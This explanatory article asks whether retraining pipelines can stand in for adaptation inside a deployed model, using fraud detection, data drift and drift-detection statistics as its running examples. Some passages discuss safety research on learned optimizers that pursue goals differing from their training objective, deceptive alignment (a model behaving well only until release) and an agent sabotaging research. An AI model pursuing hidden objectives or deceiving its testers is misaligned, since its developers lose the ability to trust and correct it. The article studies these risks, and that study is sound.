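# Retraining pipelines as a substitute for adaptation inside a deployed AI model

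## What does it mean to keep learning outside the deployed model?

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training it on past cases. The cases keep changing after training stops, as spammers find new wording, malware authors rewrite their code, and shoppers move from the high street to their phones. To keep up, the people who run the model can adjust the deployed model, which is the copy that makes the decisions, while it is in use. Or they can leave that copy unchanged and use a retraining pipeline, a separate process of recording new cases, finding out the right answers, training a new version, checking it and swapping it in.

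The difference interests people who work on AI safety because developers can test a model that stays fixed between releases before anyone depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether narrow systems can stay that simple when their inputs keep changing. Fraud detection is a good example to study because banks and payment companies have run retraining pipelines for years against people trying to evade detection.

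### One payment through the pipeline

Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud filter, Radar, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. The usual tool for finding fraud is a classifier. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* writes it as a function h(x, θ), where x is a list of numbers describing one payment, θ stands for the weights, and the output can be an estimate of the probability of fraud. Training means looking for the θ with the lowest error on past payments that the bank already knows to be fraudulent or legitimate. θ then stays fixed, and the bank evaluates the same function on every new payment.

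Suppose a customer buys headphones online. The bank's system turns the purchase into x: the amount, the merchant, the hour, and running figures about the card, such as its average weekly spend and the number of payments so far that day. The model then has to produce a score quickly, a step called serving. Radar takes in more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and answers in under 100 milliseconds.

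A deployed model is rarely the whole system. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on an industrial partner's, with five layers: checks at the terminal (PIN, balance), hand-written rules that block payments, hand-written rules that score them, the trained model, and human investigators. One sample scoring rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent. The system logs each payment that gets past the blocking rules, along with its features, to supply data for the next training set.

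A logged payment can't be used for retraining until it has a label, which marks it as fraud or genuine. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record what they learn. They usually go through the card's other recent payments too, so one call can yield several labels. Some newer systems text the cardholder instead, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a payment. Any payment that nobody disputes within a set period, such as a month, is labelled genuine by default, including fraud that both the bank and the cardholder missed. Most labels therefore arrive long after the payment.

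Investigators send in labels all day, but the bank typically waits until evening to retrain, because retraining needs a good number of them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write K<sub>t−1</sub> for the classifier built from the labels available up to day t−1, and this classifier scores every payment made on day t. The classifier that scored the headphones purchase on Tuesday was therefore trained on the labels available up to Monday, and nothing that happened on Tuesday changed it. Daily retraining is ordinary practice in fraud detection. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, an older company announcement, described nightly training and evaluation of new models. Stripe later cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours, by removing one component of its model. It also retrains custom models for individual businesses as their products, customers and fraud patterns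 change.

The new version has to pass some tests before it makes any decisions. The basic test measures its error on payments that the training run did not use. These payments should be later than the training data, since a model trained on Thursday's fraud will look unfairly good at predicting Wednesday's. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) add a list of cases on which the model must behave in a particular way, similar to unit tests in ordinary software. They also want automatic checks on the incoming data. In their example, another team changes the age field on a registration form from mandatory to optional, and the fraud model gets worse even though nobody has changed it.

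A careful team releases a new model gradually. In shadow mode, the new model scores every payment while the old one still makes the decisions. In a canary release, the new model first makes decisions for a small group of users while the team watches closely. The team also keeps the ability to roll back, which means restoring the earlier version quickly if something goes wrong. Tax and colleagues point out that a fault at the checkout can almost stop a shop's revenue, and that fraud teams release new models more often than other teams, so these precautions need to run with little manual work.

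### Drift

The bank does this because the statistics of payments change over time. Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of payments x and labels y, where y = 1 for fraud and y = 0 for a genuine payment. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in that distribution between two points in time as drift. Since P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x), the change must be in the mix of payments P(x), in the relation P(y|x) between a payment and its correct label, or in both. The overall fraud rate P(y) can change as well.

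Say a lockdown begins and the bank's customers start ordering groceries online. P(x) has changed, because there are now many more small payments to merchants that are new to the card. A payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the model may still do badly because its training data contained few payments of this kind.

Or suppose thieves steal a large batch of card numbers, and the fraud rate rises from one payment in 1,000 to three while the mix of tricks stays the same. This is a change in P(y), which *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes as a shift in the volumes of good and bad purchases. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is fraudulent equal the overall odds of fraud times a factor that depends only on the payment's features. That factor hasn't changed, so the odds roughly triple for every payment. A payment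 that should have scored 0.30 before should now score about 0.56. The old model still ranks payments in the right order, but its scores are too low.

Now suppose a gang notices that the bank never questions small donations to charity, and starts using them to test which stolen cards still work. Payments that look like ordinary donations are now often fraudulent. P(y|x) has changed for those payments and hardly at all for the rest, so the model's ranking is wrong and rescaling the scores won't fix it. This is concept drift in the strict sense, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, though many authors use the term for all three cases.

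Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. It is abrupt when the new pattern replaces the old one all at once, as when a shop switches to a new checkout page overnight. It is gradual when the two coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share. Some authors add incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes through intermediate forms, with no clear boundary between old and new. In recurring drift, an old pattern disappears and later returns. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud that spikes each year around Black Friday.

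Drift is natural when people change their behavior without trying to fool the model, as the lockdown shoppers did, and adversarial when they change it to beat the model, as the gang did. Tax and colleagues expect fraudsters to modify failed attempts until something works, and they say that fraud systems therefore experience drift almost constantly. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual, because fraudsters do more of what succeeds and less of what fails, while changes to the shop's own software tend to cause sudden, natural drift. Fraudsters also sometimes retry old tricks to see whether the system still catches them. If a bank trains its model only on the last few weeks of data, the model may no longer recognize last year's fraud when somebody tries it again.

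### Learning in the weights or in the input

The bank's model could learn the charity trick without a retraining pipeline if engineers let every newly labelled payment, or every small batch, slightly adjust the deployed model's θ, which is called an incremental update. Tax and colleagues note that research on data streams concentrates on such methods because they save computation, but respond that e-commerce companies have the resources to retrain every day. Some neural networks go further and change part of their weights while producing an answer, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) discusses as test-time training.

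The other route is through the input. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can take a few worked examples in its prompt and handle the next case accordingly, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context adaptation, and it can outlast a single session if the software around the model saves notes and feeds them back in. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes such a loop for an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools. The agent retrieves a stored skill, applies it through the frozen model, and rewrites the skill based on the result. A fraud team could do something similar by giving a language model a file of recent cases and adding the charity trick to it. The model would then answer differently on the next odd donation without any retraining. *Learning on the Job* (2026) favours external memory partly because every change to the weights requires new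 evaluation and safety checks, though changes to the memory might need them too. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation in context with adaptation in weights and urges developers to study them together.

A continual learner is a system that undergoes lasting updates while in use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines this formally for language-model agents. An update operator takes the weights θ<sub>n</sub>, the persistent state s<sub>n</sub> of the software around the model, and a record of experience and feedback, and returns θ<sub>n+1</sub> and s<sub>n+1</sub>. A lasting change to either the weights or the state is enough to count as learning. The fraud model K<sub>t−1</sub> does not learn in this sense on the day it serves. Its running figures about each card change during the day, but they are facts about the card, and the model uses them in the same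 way throughout.

The bank's operation as a whole is arguably a continual learner, since it updates θ every night. The practical difference is when a change takes effect. The pipeline's update produces a candidate that is not used to decide payments until it passes its tests, while a model that learns in use applies each change to the next payment.

### Heuristics and learned optimizers

A fixed heuristic has constant weights and applies the rules that training put there, without searching for solutions to a goal of its own. The distinction comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Outward behaviour is not enough to show whether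 a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle because a human designer compared ways of doing so, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers are generally like this as well, and a fraud classifier looks much the same. Training searched through settings of θ, and the resulting classifier performs one long calculation from x to a score.

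The leading chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues considered choose moves by tree search. They look ahead through possible moves and replies, using learned heuristics to judge which lines are promising. Programmers wrote that search by hand. The safety worry is that training could produce a network that searches without anyone having designed it to, because searching helps it score well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer. They illustrate the idea with TreeQN, a game-playing network that plans through a tree of predicted future states. Its designers built the tree in, but training could conceivably find a similar algorithm unaided. The network's objective would then be whatever worked on the training cases, which may not be what its developers wanted.

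Whether a model searches does not depend on whether its weights change. A chess program with frozen weights still searches at every move, and a fraud filter that updates itself after each payment may never search. Keeping the weights constant between releases therefore does not prevent search, but a retraining pipeline might remove one reason for wanting it, the need to cope with new situations on the spot.

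*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed treating advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks rather than as a single agent. Drexler stressed that learning can be separated from performing the task. Developers can pool the experience of many copies, such as self-driving cars, train centrally, test the result and ship it as fixed software. They can also use training to suppress planning that is irrelevant to the task. On this view, a narrow service needs no open-ended search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues, writing the same year, agreed that restricting tasks might make learned optimizers less likely, but pointed out that a model that searches can adjust to an unfamiliar situation at once, whereas training can only change the model afterwards. This is a bigger problem in fraud detection, where unfamiliar situations come from people looking for whatever the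 model gets wrong. The reply is to retrain quickly. The model misses a new kind of fraud for a while, then developers collect the labels and release a version that catches it.

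## Why would it matter for safety where the adaptation happens?

Suppose two banks lose the same amount to the charity trick over a week and then stop it. At one, engineers collect labels, train a new version of the fraud model and release it. At the other, the deployed model learns to catch the trick on its own. The first bank tested its new version before release and can roll it back. The second tested a model that adapts by itself, and has to hope it will keep adapting well in situations the tests didn't cover.

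The hope may be misplaced because a search needs an objective, and nobody writes down the objective of a search that emerges in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The developers reward it for reaching doors, but an agent that aims for red things earns the same reward, so no test in those mazes can distinguish it from one that aims for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent that aims for red things will go efficiently to the wrong place, whereas an agent that follows a heuristic would probably also fail, but mostly by getting lost.

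A fraud filter that only outputs a score is very different from an agent in a maze. The objection to keeping the filter simple is that a more varied job may favor models that search.

### The pull toward search

Hubinger and colleagues treat training and run-time search as two places to use the same resource, which they call optimization power. They measure it in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate strategies, so ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates down to one. Training uses bits to choose weights that give the finished model good rules. The model can also use bits of its own when it runs, by comparing possible answers for the current case.

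Developers usually put far more computation into training a model than into running it, so the result is a bundle of well-tuned heuristics. Relying on these heuristics gets harder as cases become more varied, because training has to find rules that hold for any case that might come up, while a search at run time only has to find an answer for the case at hand. Developers can also only train for an unexpected case after it has come up.

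The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose there are N kinds of case, and each needs its own strategy that has nothing in common with the others. Let P be the total number of bits that training can supply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits that the finished model spends searching on each case, and let f(x) be the number of training bits it takes to produce a model that can search that well. Training then has P − f(x) bits left for tuning rules, and has to share them among N kinds of case. Each case gets (P − f(x))/N bits from training and x bits from the model's own search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will settle on the x that makes the sum largest:

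x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], with f(x) no larger than P

Here argmax means "the value of x that maximizes". As N grows, the tuning for each case shrinks toward nothing, but x does not, because the model uses the same search ability on every case.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. Suppose f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the one before, and P = 10,000. The sum then grows until x = N/2, where the tuning lost to another bit of search would cancel what that bit adds. The search also can't use more than the whole budget, so x can't exceed √10,000 = 100.

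| Kinds of case (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Tuning bits per case | Total bits per case | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search improves the total by 0.25 percent with 10 kinds of case and by 25 percent with 100. With 1,000 kinds, search makes the total ten times as large, and training works best when everything is devoted to search.

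The exact numbers depend on f. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may not help until much of its machinery is in place, so training, which improves a model in small steps, may never find one. We can model this by adding a fixed number of bits for any search at all. If that number is 400, on top of the x², the best amount of search is zero unless N is above 40.

Hubinger and colleagues also admit that N is vague. A gang might test stolen cards with small donations one year and cheap phone apps the next. If each trick counts as a separate kind of case, there are probably thousands. But both of these appear as a burst of small payments on a card that rarely makes them, so one rule might catch both. Assuming that the strategies have nothing in common therefore makes fraud look more diverse than it is. Speed also limits x, because a filter that must answer in under 100 milliseconds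 can't search for long. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics worked out in advance.

Training may also produce a search for reasons that have less to do with novelty. It tends to favor simple solutions, and a short program that solves any maze can be simpler than a long list of turns for one maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough preference for simplicity could yield a general maze-solver even from training on a single maze. They also think tasks that involve predicting people are riskier, because people plan, and a model that can represent planning may be able to use the same machinery to plan for itself. Fraud detection involves predicting people to some extent.

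### How often does this happen?

There is almost no evidence that drift turns ordinary classifiers into learned optimizers, and some types of model can't contain one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a tabular model, which learns a separate answer for every possible input and so has nowhere to run a search. The same is true of logistic regressions and decision trees. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree puts a payment through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. Even if a bank retrains these models for years on increasingly unusual fraud, only the weights or the questions will change.

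Neural networks have room for a search, and researchers have found learned planning in a few of them. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the machine-learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The training method rewarded success and included no planning algorithm, but the network learned to plan. It stores the future paths of the boxes and the player in 59 of its internal channels, extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drops paths that run into obstacles. When the researchers erased the contents of those channels, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%,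 and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective already differs slightly from the training objective. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the stored paths don't record their length. The network still favors short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned objective can differ from the training reward even when the behavior looks right. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which seem to reason, optimize a goal internally.

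Sokoban fits the toy model well, since each puzzle is different and the player has to work out the moves. But it is a poor guide to fraud filters, because the network's designers chose its structure for a game that demands long plans. The network carries a memory from move to move and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

Finding a search inside a network isn't enough to predict how the network will act. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, uses a network that has learned to look several moves ahead, partly by imitating the results of a hand-written search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move this network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move appeared at an earlier layer but was not the network's final choice. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers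 favored safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A network can evidently contain a search and still act on habit in many positions, so a test of its moves alone would underestimate its ability to look ahead.

The evidence closest to drift comes from models with a memory. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) used a game with two slot machines. One always pays nothing. The other's average payout changes from game to game, usually a loss but sometimes a gain, and single payouts vary around that average. A player with a limited number of pulls can use a few to find out whether the risky machine is worth playing in this game, or can leave it alone. Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best strategy mathematically and then trained networks on the game. When the risky machine's average differed a lot between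 games, the networks learned to explore and then choose. When it differed little, or when single payouts were so noisy that finding out took too long, they learned to play the safe machine every time.

The boundary between these outcomes is sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks at a setting close to it, where learning was slightly the better strategy. Some of the networks explored and others never tried the risky machine, although they differed only in their random starting points. Longer games favored exploring. So variety pushes training toward models that adapt at run time, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, but only if the model has time left to use what it learns. A fraud classifier that scores each payment separately gains nothing by exploring, like a player with a single pull.

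In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of sequence model on data whose source switched at hidden moments, and the models learned to predict as if they were inferring when the switches had happened. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) worked with tables, the kind of data a bank has. They built a network that takes an entire training dataset as input and makes its predictions in one pass, and they trained it on artificial datasets whose underlying causes change over time. Both groups chose changing data because they wanted a model that adapts. Nobody seems to have shown that a bank retraining a classifier every night would get such a model by accident. A model could also infer that its data have changed without pursuing a goal.

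The objection is therefore weak for today's fraud filters. It is more serious for large networks with memory and varied tasks, which developers might adopt if simple models could not keep up.

### Learning in one place, working in another

Drexler argues that an AI system can keep up with change without a model that adapts by itself. People tend to assume otherwise because a person who is good at something is usually still learning it. But an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve a hard problem, and nobody would call that unintelligent. Software routinely separates ability from learning in the same way. On Drexler's account, people who overlook this assume that a capable system must change constantly, and is therefore likely to be unstable and hard to understand.

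Drexler grants that developers could have a system replace its own code and call this self-modification. But he expects central training on pooled records to do better, partly because it can use more computation than any single copy has.

The advantage grows with the number of copies. M copies gather experience M times as fast as one copy would, and each bears only 1/M of the cost of training. Asking people for advice also becomes practical. Owners would not want a car that asked them about every new situation, but if a hundred thousand cars share the answers, each owner is asked very rarely. Tesla was already producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware when Drexler wrote.

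Drexler applies the same arithmetic to mistakes. If one of M copies encounters a new error and developers correct the cause before any others encounter it, any particular copy's chance of encountering it is at most 1/M. With 100,000 cars, that is 0.001%. If k copies encounter the error before the correction arrives, the chance is k/M.

This argument is strong for self-driving cars, where an odd road layout surprises one car at a time. It is weaker for fraud, because every card at a bank depends on the same model, and a gang that finds a weakness in it will use it on as many cards as it can before the bank reacts. The k in k/M then depends on how fast the gang works.

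Drexler made this case in 2019, before large language models became common, and has since revisited it with them in mind. The separation between learning and working now looks even clearer, since a language model gains strong abilities from text without practicing the tasks it will later do. Developers can then tune one general model for many narrow jobs, which pools experience more broadly than a fleet of cars does. Other parts of the case now look weaker. It treated the complexity of a single general system as a reason to prefer many narrow ones, and language models have significantly weakened that argument. General agents also look easier to build than they did, because a prompt can be enough to make a language model play the part of a system with goals.

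### Putting the two arguments together

Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor Drexler put a retraining schedule into the toy model, but one is easy to add. In the table's row with 100 kinds of case, the best amount of search is 50. If those kinds are spread evenly over ten weeks and developers retrain every week with the full budget P, each version has to cover only ten kinds. N is then 10, so the best amount of search falls to 5, and the total for each case rises from 125 bits to 1,002.5. If search also has the starting overhead of 400 bits, the best amount falls to zero.

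Dividing broad work among many narrow services keeps N small too. Retraining divides the work by date instead, and a bank can do both.

The calculation favors the pipeline in several ways, including by giving it ten full budgets and the frozen model only one. If developers split a single budget over the ten weeks, each retrain gets 1,000 bits. The best amount of search is still 5, but each case now gets only 102.5 bits, fewer than the 125 from one frozen model that searches. A company that is short of computation could therefore be better off with the frozen model. This comparison is probably too harsh on the pipeline, since a new version can usually start from the old one, but the reply still works only if retraining takes little computation.

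The calculation also assumes that each version can forget earlier cases. But fraudsters return to old tricks, and a model that has to recognize every kind of case so far will have 100 to cover by the tenth week, which brings the best amount of search back to 50.

Timing matters most. The calculation assumes that a version trained for a given week's ten kinds of case is ready when they arrive, but in practice training starts after the cases appear. The update lag is the time from the first appearance of a new pattern until a model trained on it is in use. With a lag of one week, a trick that lasts four weeks goes unanswered for a quarter of its life, and a trick that disappears within the week is gone before the new version is ready. For tricks that short-lived, the tuning term adds nothing however large P is, and only x counts. If most new cases in a field were like this, developers would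 have the same reason as before to want a model that reacts on the spot, either by searching or by adapting through its input with fixed weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys the latter approach.

### What has to go right

Retraining can replace search only if five conditions hold. First, somebody has to notice the change. A pipeline can retrain every night without anyone noticing anything, but a person or a statistical test still has to discover that the new version misses the new fraud tactic. Missed fraud gets a low score, so it looks the same as a genuine payment until someone complains.

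Retraining also depends on timely, correct labels. A bank that retrains its fraud model on last month's labels gets a model suited to last month's fraud. Because the bank treats undisputed payments as genuine, fraud that nobody reports enters the training set as normal behavior, and retraining more often only trains the model on the same error again.

Retraining has to be affordable and prompt, for the reasons in the calculation above. Testing takes time too, so a team under pressure to shorten its update lag can do so by testing less, but that would give up the main safety advantage of making changes outside the deployed model.

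An update has to arrive before the model does too much harm. Until the new version is in place, the damage can be as large as the worst loss from one decision multiplied by the number of decisions. This is tolerable for a shop that occasionally loses a pair of headphones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the condition precise for an AI agent that does research for its developers. It outlines how they could argue that the agent is safe, relying on continued training during use to keep its error rate steady as its inputs change. The expected number of bad actions has to stay below the number needed to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 10,000 is bad, the developers should expect about ten bad actions. If sabotage takes a thousand, training can correct the agent well before it reaches that number.

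Correction comes too late if a single bad action can cause severe harm, and the sketch includes the caveat that its argument fails in such high-stakes settings. This is mostly not a problem for fraud detection, but it often is for malware detection, where a single missed file can let an attacker encrypt a company's disks and a better detector the following week won't recover the data.

Finally, moving adaptation into a retraining pipeline improves safety only if the pipeline doesn't bring the risk back. A pipeline is itself an optimizer, and the more of it developers automate, the more choices they leave to a process they aren't watching. Hubinger and colleagues worry that if an automated process designs the model as well as training it, it has to find one recipe that works for every problem it receives, which may favor compact general solutions such as search. Repeated testing could also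 select for a model that behaves well only until its release, an extreme possibility known as deceptive alignment. Drexler is much more optimistic about separate services, but he still warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behavior, and he sees no sharp boundary between an agent and a system that merely reacts.

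## How does a pipeline notice that its model has gone stale?

Detecting drift is useful even to a bank that retrains every night. If the bank knows the current model has stopped working, it can send more payments to investigators in the meantime and leave misleading old cases out of the next training set. A company that retrains only when an alarm goes off depends entirely on the alarm.

Drift detectors come in three types. Error-based tests count the model's mistakes, which requires labels. Input-based tests compare recent inputs with older ones and don't use labels. Confidence-based methods use the model's confidence to estimate how often it is wrong.

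### Counting mistakes

The classic error-based test is the drift detection method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. The model decides each case and then receives the correct answer. After i cases, p<sub>i</sub> is the share it got wrong, and s<sub>i</sub> = √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/i) is the standard deviation of that share. As long as the data stay the same, p<sub>i</sub> should fall or level off while the model learns. DDM remembers the values p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub> from the moment when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> was lowest, and compares every later result with them:

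warning: p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>

drift: p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>

When the error reaches the warning level, the method starts setting cases aside. If the error then reaches the drift level, the method trains a new model on those cases alone. If the error falls back, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

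Suppose a model has made mistakes on 5% of its first 2,000 labelled cases, and this is its best point so far. s<sub>min</sub> is about 0.005, the warning level is 0.060 and the drift level is 0.065. If the model starts getting 15% of new cases wrong, the running total reaches the warning level after about 100 more cases and the drift level after about 210. If the same jump comes after 20,000 cases, reaching the drift level takes about 630 more, because the new mistakes are averaged with a much longer record of good results.

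Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, most of which reversed the correct answers or replaced the rule every 1,000 cases. On one of them, a neural network's final error was 0.489 without DDM and 0.019 with it. They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, where nobody knew when drift had occurred. The task was to predict whether the price would go up or down on the last day. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error of 0.187, and one trained on the cases that DDM selected had an error of 0.104. This matched the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates, which relied on test answers that wouldn't be available in practice.

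ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does away with the fixed reference point. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent results and try splitting it into an older and a newer part at many different places. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. For parts with n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> cases, and n cases in total, the threshold is

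ε<sub>cut</sub> = √( (1/2m) · ln(4/δ′) ), where m = 1/(1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>) and δ′ = δ/n

Here δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts, and dividing it by n allows for the many places where the algorithm tries a split. With 500 cases on each side and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and δ′ is 0.000002. The logarithm is then 14.5, and the threshold is √(14.5/500), or about 0.17. A rise in the model's error rate from 5% to 25% will therefore set off the alarm, but a rise from 5% to 9% won't.

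More data lowers the threshold slowly. Comparing the latest 500 cases with the previous 10,000 only lowers it to 0.13. Detecting a three-point rise between two equal parts takes about 20,000 labelled cases in each part. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a less cautious formula that uses the variance of the results in the window. With that formula, if the model is wrong on 10% of the cases in the window, the threshold for two parts of 500 is about 0.14.

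Staleness is harder to notice in a fraud model because fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that stops catching fraud entirely raises its overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A bank can instead track the share of frauds the model catches, but only frauds count toward that measure, and collecting 500 of them may take 500,000 payments.

### False alarms

DDM signals drift at three standard deviations, and it never raised an alarm on a census dataset where nothing should have been changing. But *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, some with a change halfway through and some with none, using ten versions of each. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the streams in which nothing changed. Every other setting Oda tried also gave false alarms.

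Part of the reason is probably that DDM checks after every case and compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which may be partly luck. A rule that gets thousands of chances to fire is likely to raise a false alarm eventually. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a team that tests its model once a day and treats p < 0.05 as a sign of trouble. If the tests are independent, the team should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model is working perfectly.

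Some newer monitors can keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often a team checks them. They keep a score that works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the data have changed. If they haven't, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the game lasts, so the team raises the alarm at 20. In Oda's tests, a monitor of this kind took 20% longer to detect a change than one that repeated an ordinary test.

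ADWIN had the opposite problem in the same benchmark, missing 60% of the changes in streams where the boundary between the two classes moved slightly. On these streams, a model that never retrained got 86.7% of cases right and one that retrained got 91.7%, a gap of only about five points. Where a completely new rule replaced the old one, the gap was 26 points, and ADWIN found the change.

A rising error rate also doesn't prove that P(y|x) has changed. The lockdown could raise it by sending the model more of the payments it was always bad at. The error-based detectors in Oda's benchmark raised alarms on streams where only the inputs had changed. An error rate can stay level during real concept drift if the model gets better on some cases as it gets worse on others. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a formal result that no test based only on a model's errors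 can detect every such change.

### Comparing inputs

Input-based tests are attractive because the inputs are available immediately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new values of a single feature, such as the amount of a payment. For every possible amount, it computes the share of old payments and the share of new payments that fall below it. The KS distance is the largest gap between those two shares, and a formula gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.

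Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI, instead. The analyst sorts a feature into bins, and if bin i held a share a<sub>i</sub> of the old payments and holds b<sub>i</sub> of the new ones, then

PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (b<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>) · ln(b<sub>i</sub>/a<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose 50% of payments used to be under $20, 30% were between $20 and $100, and 20% were larger. In the lockdown the shares become 75%, 15% and 10%. The three terms of the PSI are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 0.27. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that financial companies usually treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, and that this threshold is a convention with no known error rate.

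Both measures look at one feature at a time, so they miss changes in how features combine. The bank might have as many small payments as before, and as many payments at 3 a.m., but the small ones might now all happen at 3 a.m. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this. It uses a function k that measures how similar two payments are across all their features, and it compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups:

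MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are old payments, z and z′ are new ones, and E means the average over random pairs. If old and new payments come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

All of these tests share the weakness that inputs can change a great deal without making the model any worse. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports this for three sales-forecasting models already in use. The models predicted how many units of each product each store would sell, and data scientists retrained them every month. Eck and colleagues hoped that a daily test on the features and predictions would show when a model needed retraining sooner. Every KS test they reported was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in operation.

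This happens because the samples are so large. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a KS distance of 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million cases the threshold falls to 0.0005. In one comparison the distance was 0.065, about 20 times the first threshold, with a p-value around 10<sup>−16</sup>. Yet the old and new curves had nearly the same shape, and the forecasts were as accurate as before. The study covers at most a few weeks of March 2022 for each model, and accuracy held steady, so it can't show whether the tests would have given early warning of a real failure.

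A pipeline can look for large shifts instead of statistically significant ones. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that does this by testing whether the new data could come from a distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. This would silence most of the alarms on the sales forecasts, but it would also miss fraud. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and every fraudster changes tactics, the KS distance on any feature can rise by at most 0.001. Even the strict limit for 332,000 cases is three times that. A bank could run the test on a narrower group, such as small donations, where the gang's payments make up a larger share. But it would need many such groups to cover tricks it hasn't thought of, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

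The other weakness is worse because no better test can remove it. Suppose a charity's appeal ends on the day the gang starts testing stolen cards, and the gang's donations replace the genuine ones one for one, with the same amounts at the same hours. P(x) stays the same, while P(y|x) for small donations changes completely. A test without labels can only compute a number from the payments and the model's scores, which the model computes from the payments. Since the distribution of payments hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of that number. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days will therefore raise an alarm on 5% of the gang's days, which is no better than chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proves a version of this for models that rank stocks, where no way of combining predicted errors across the stocks beats chance when only P(y|x) has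 changed.

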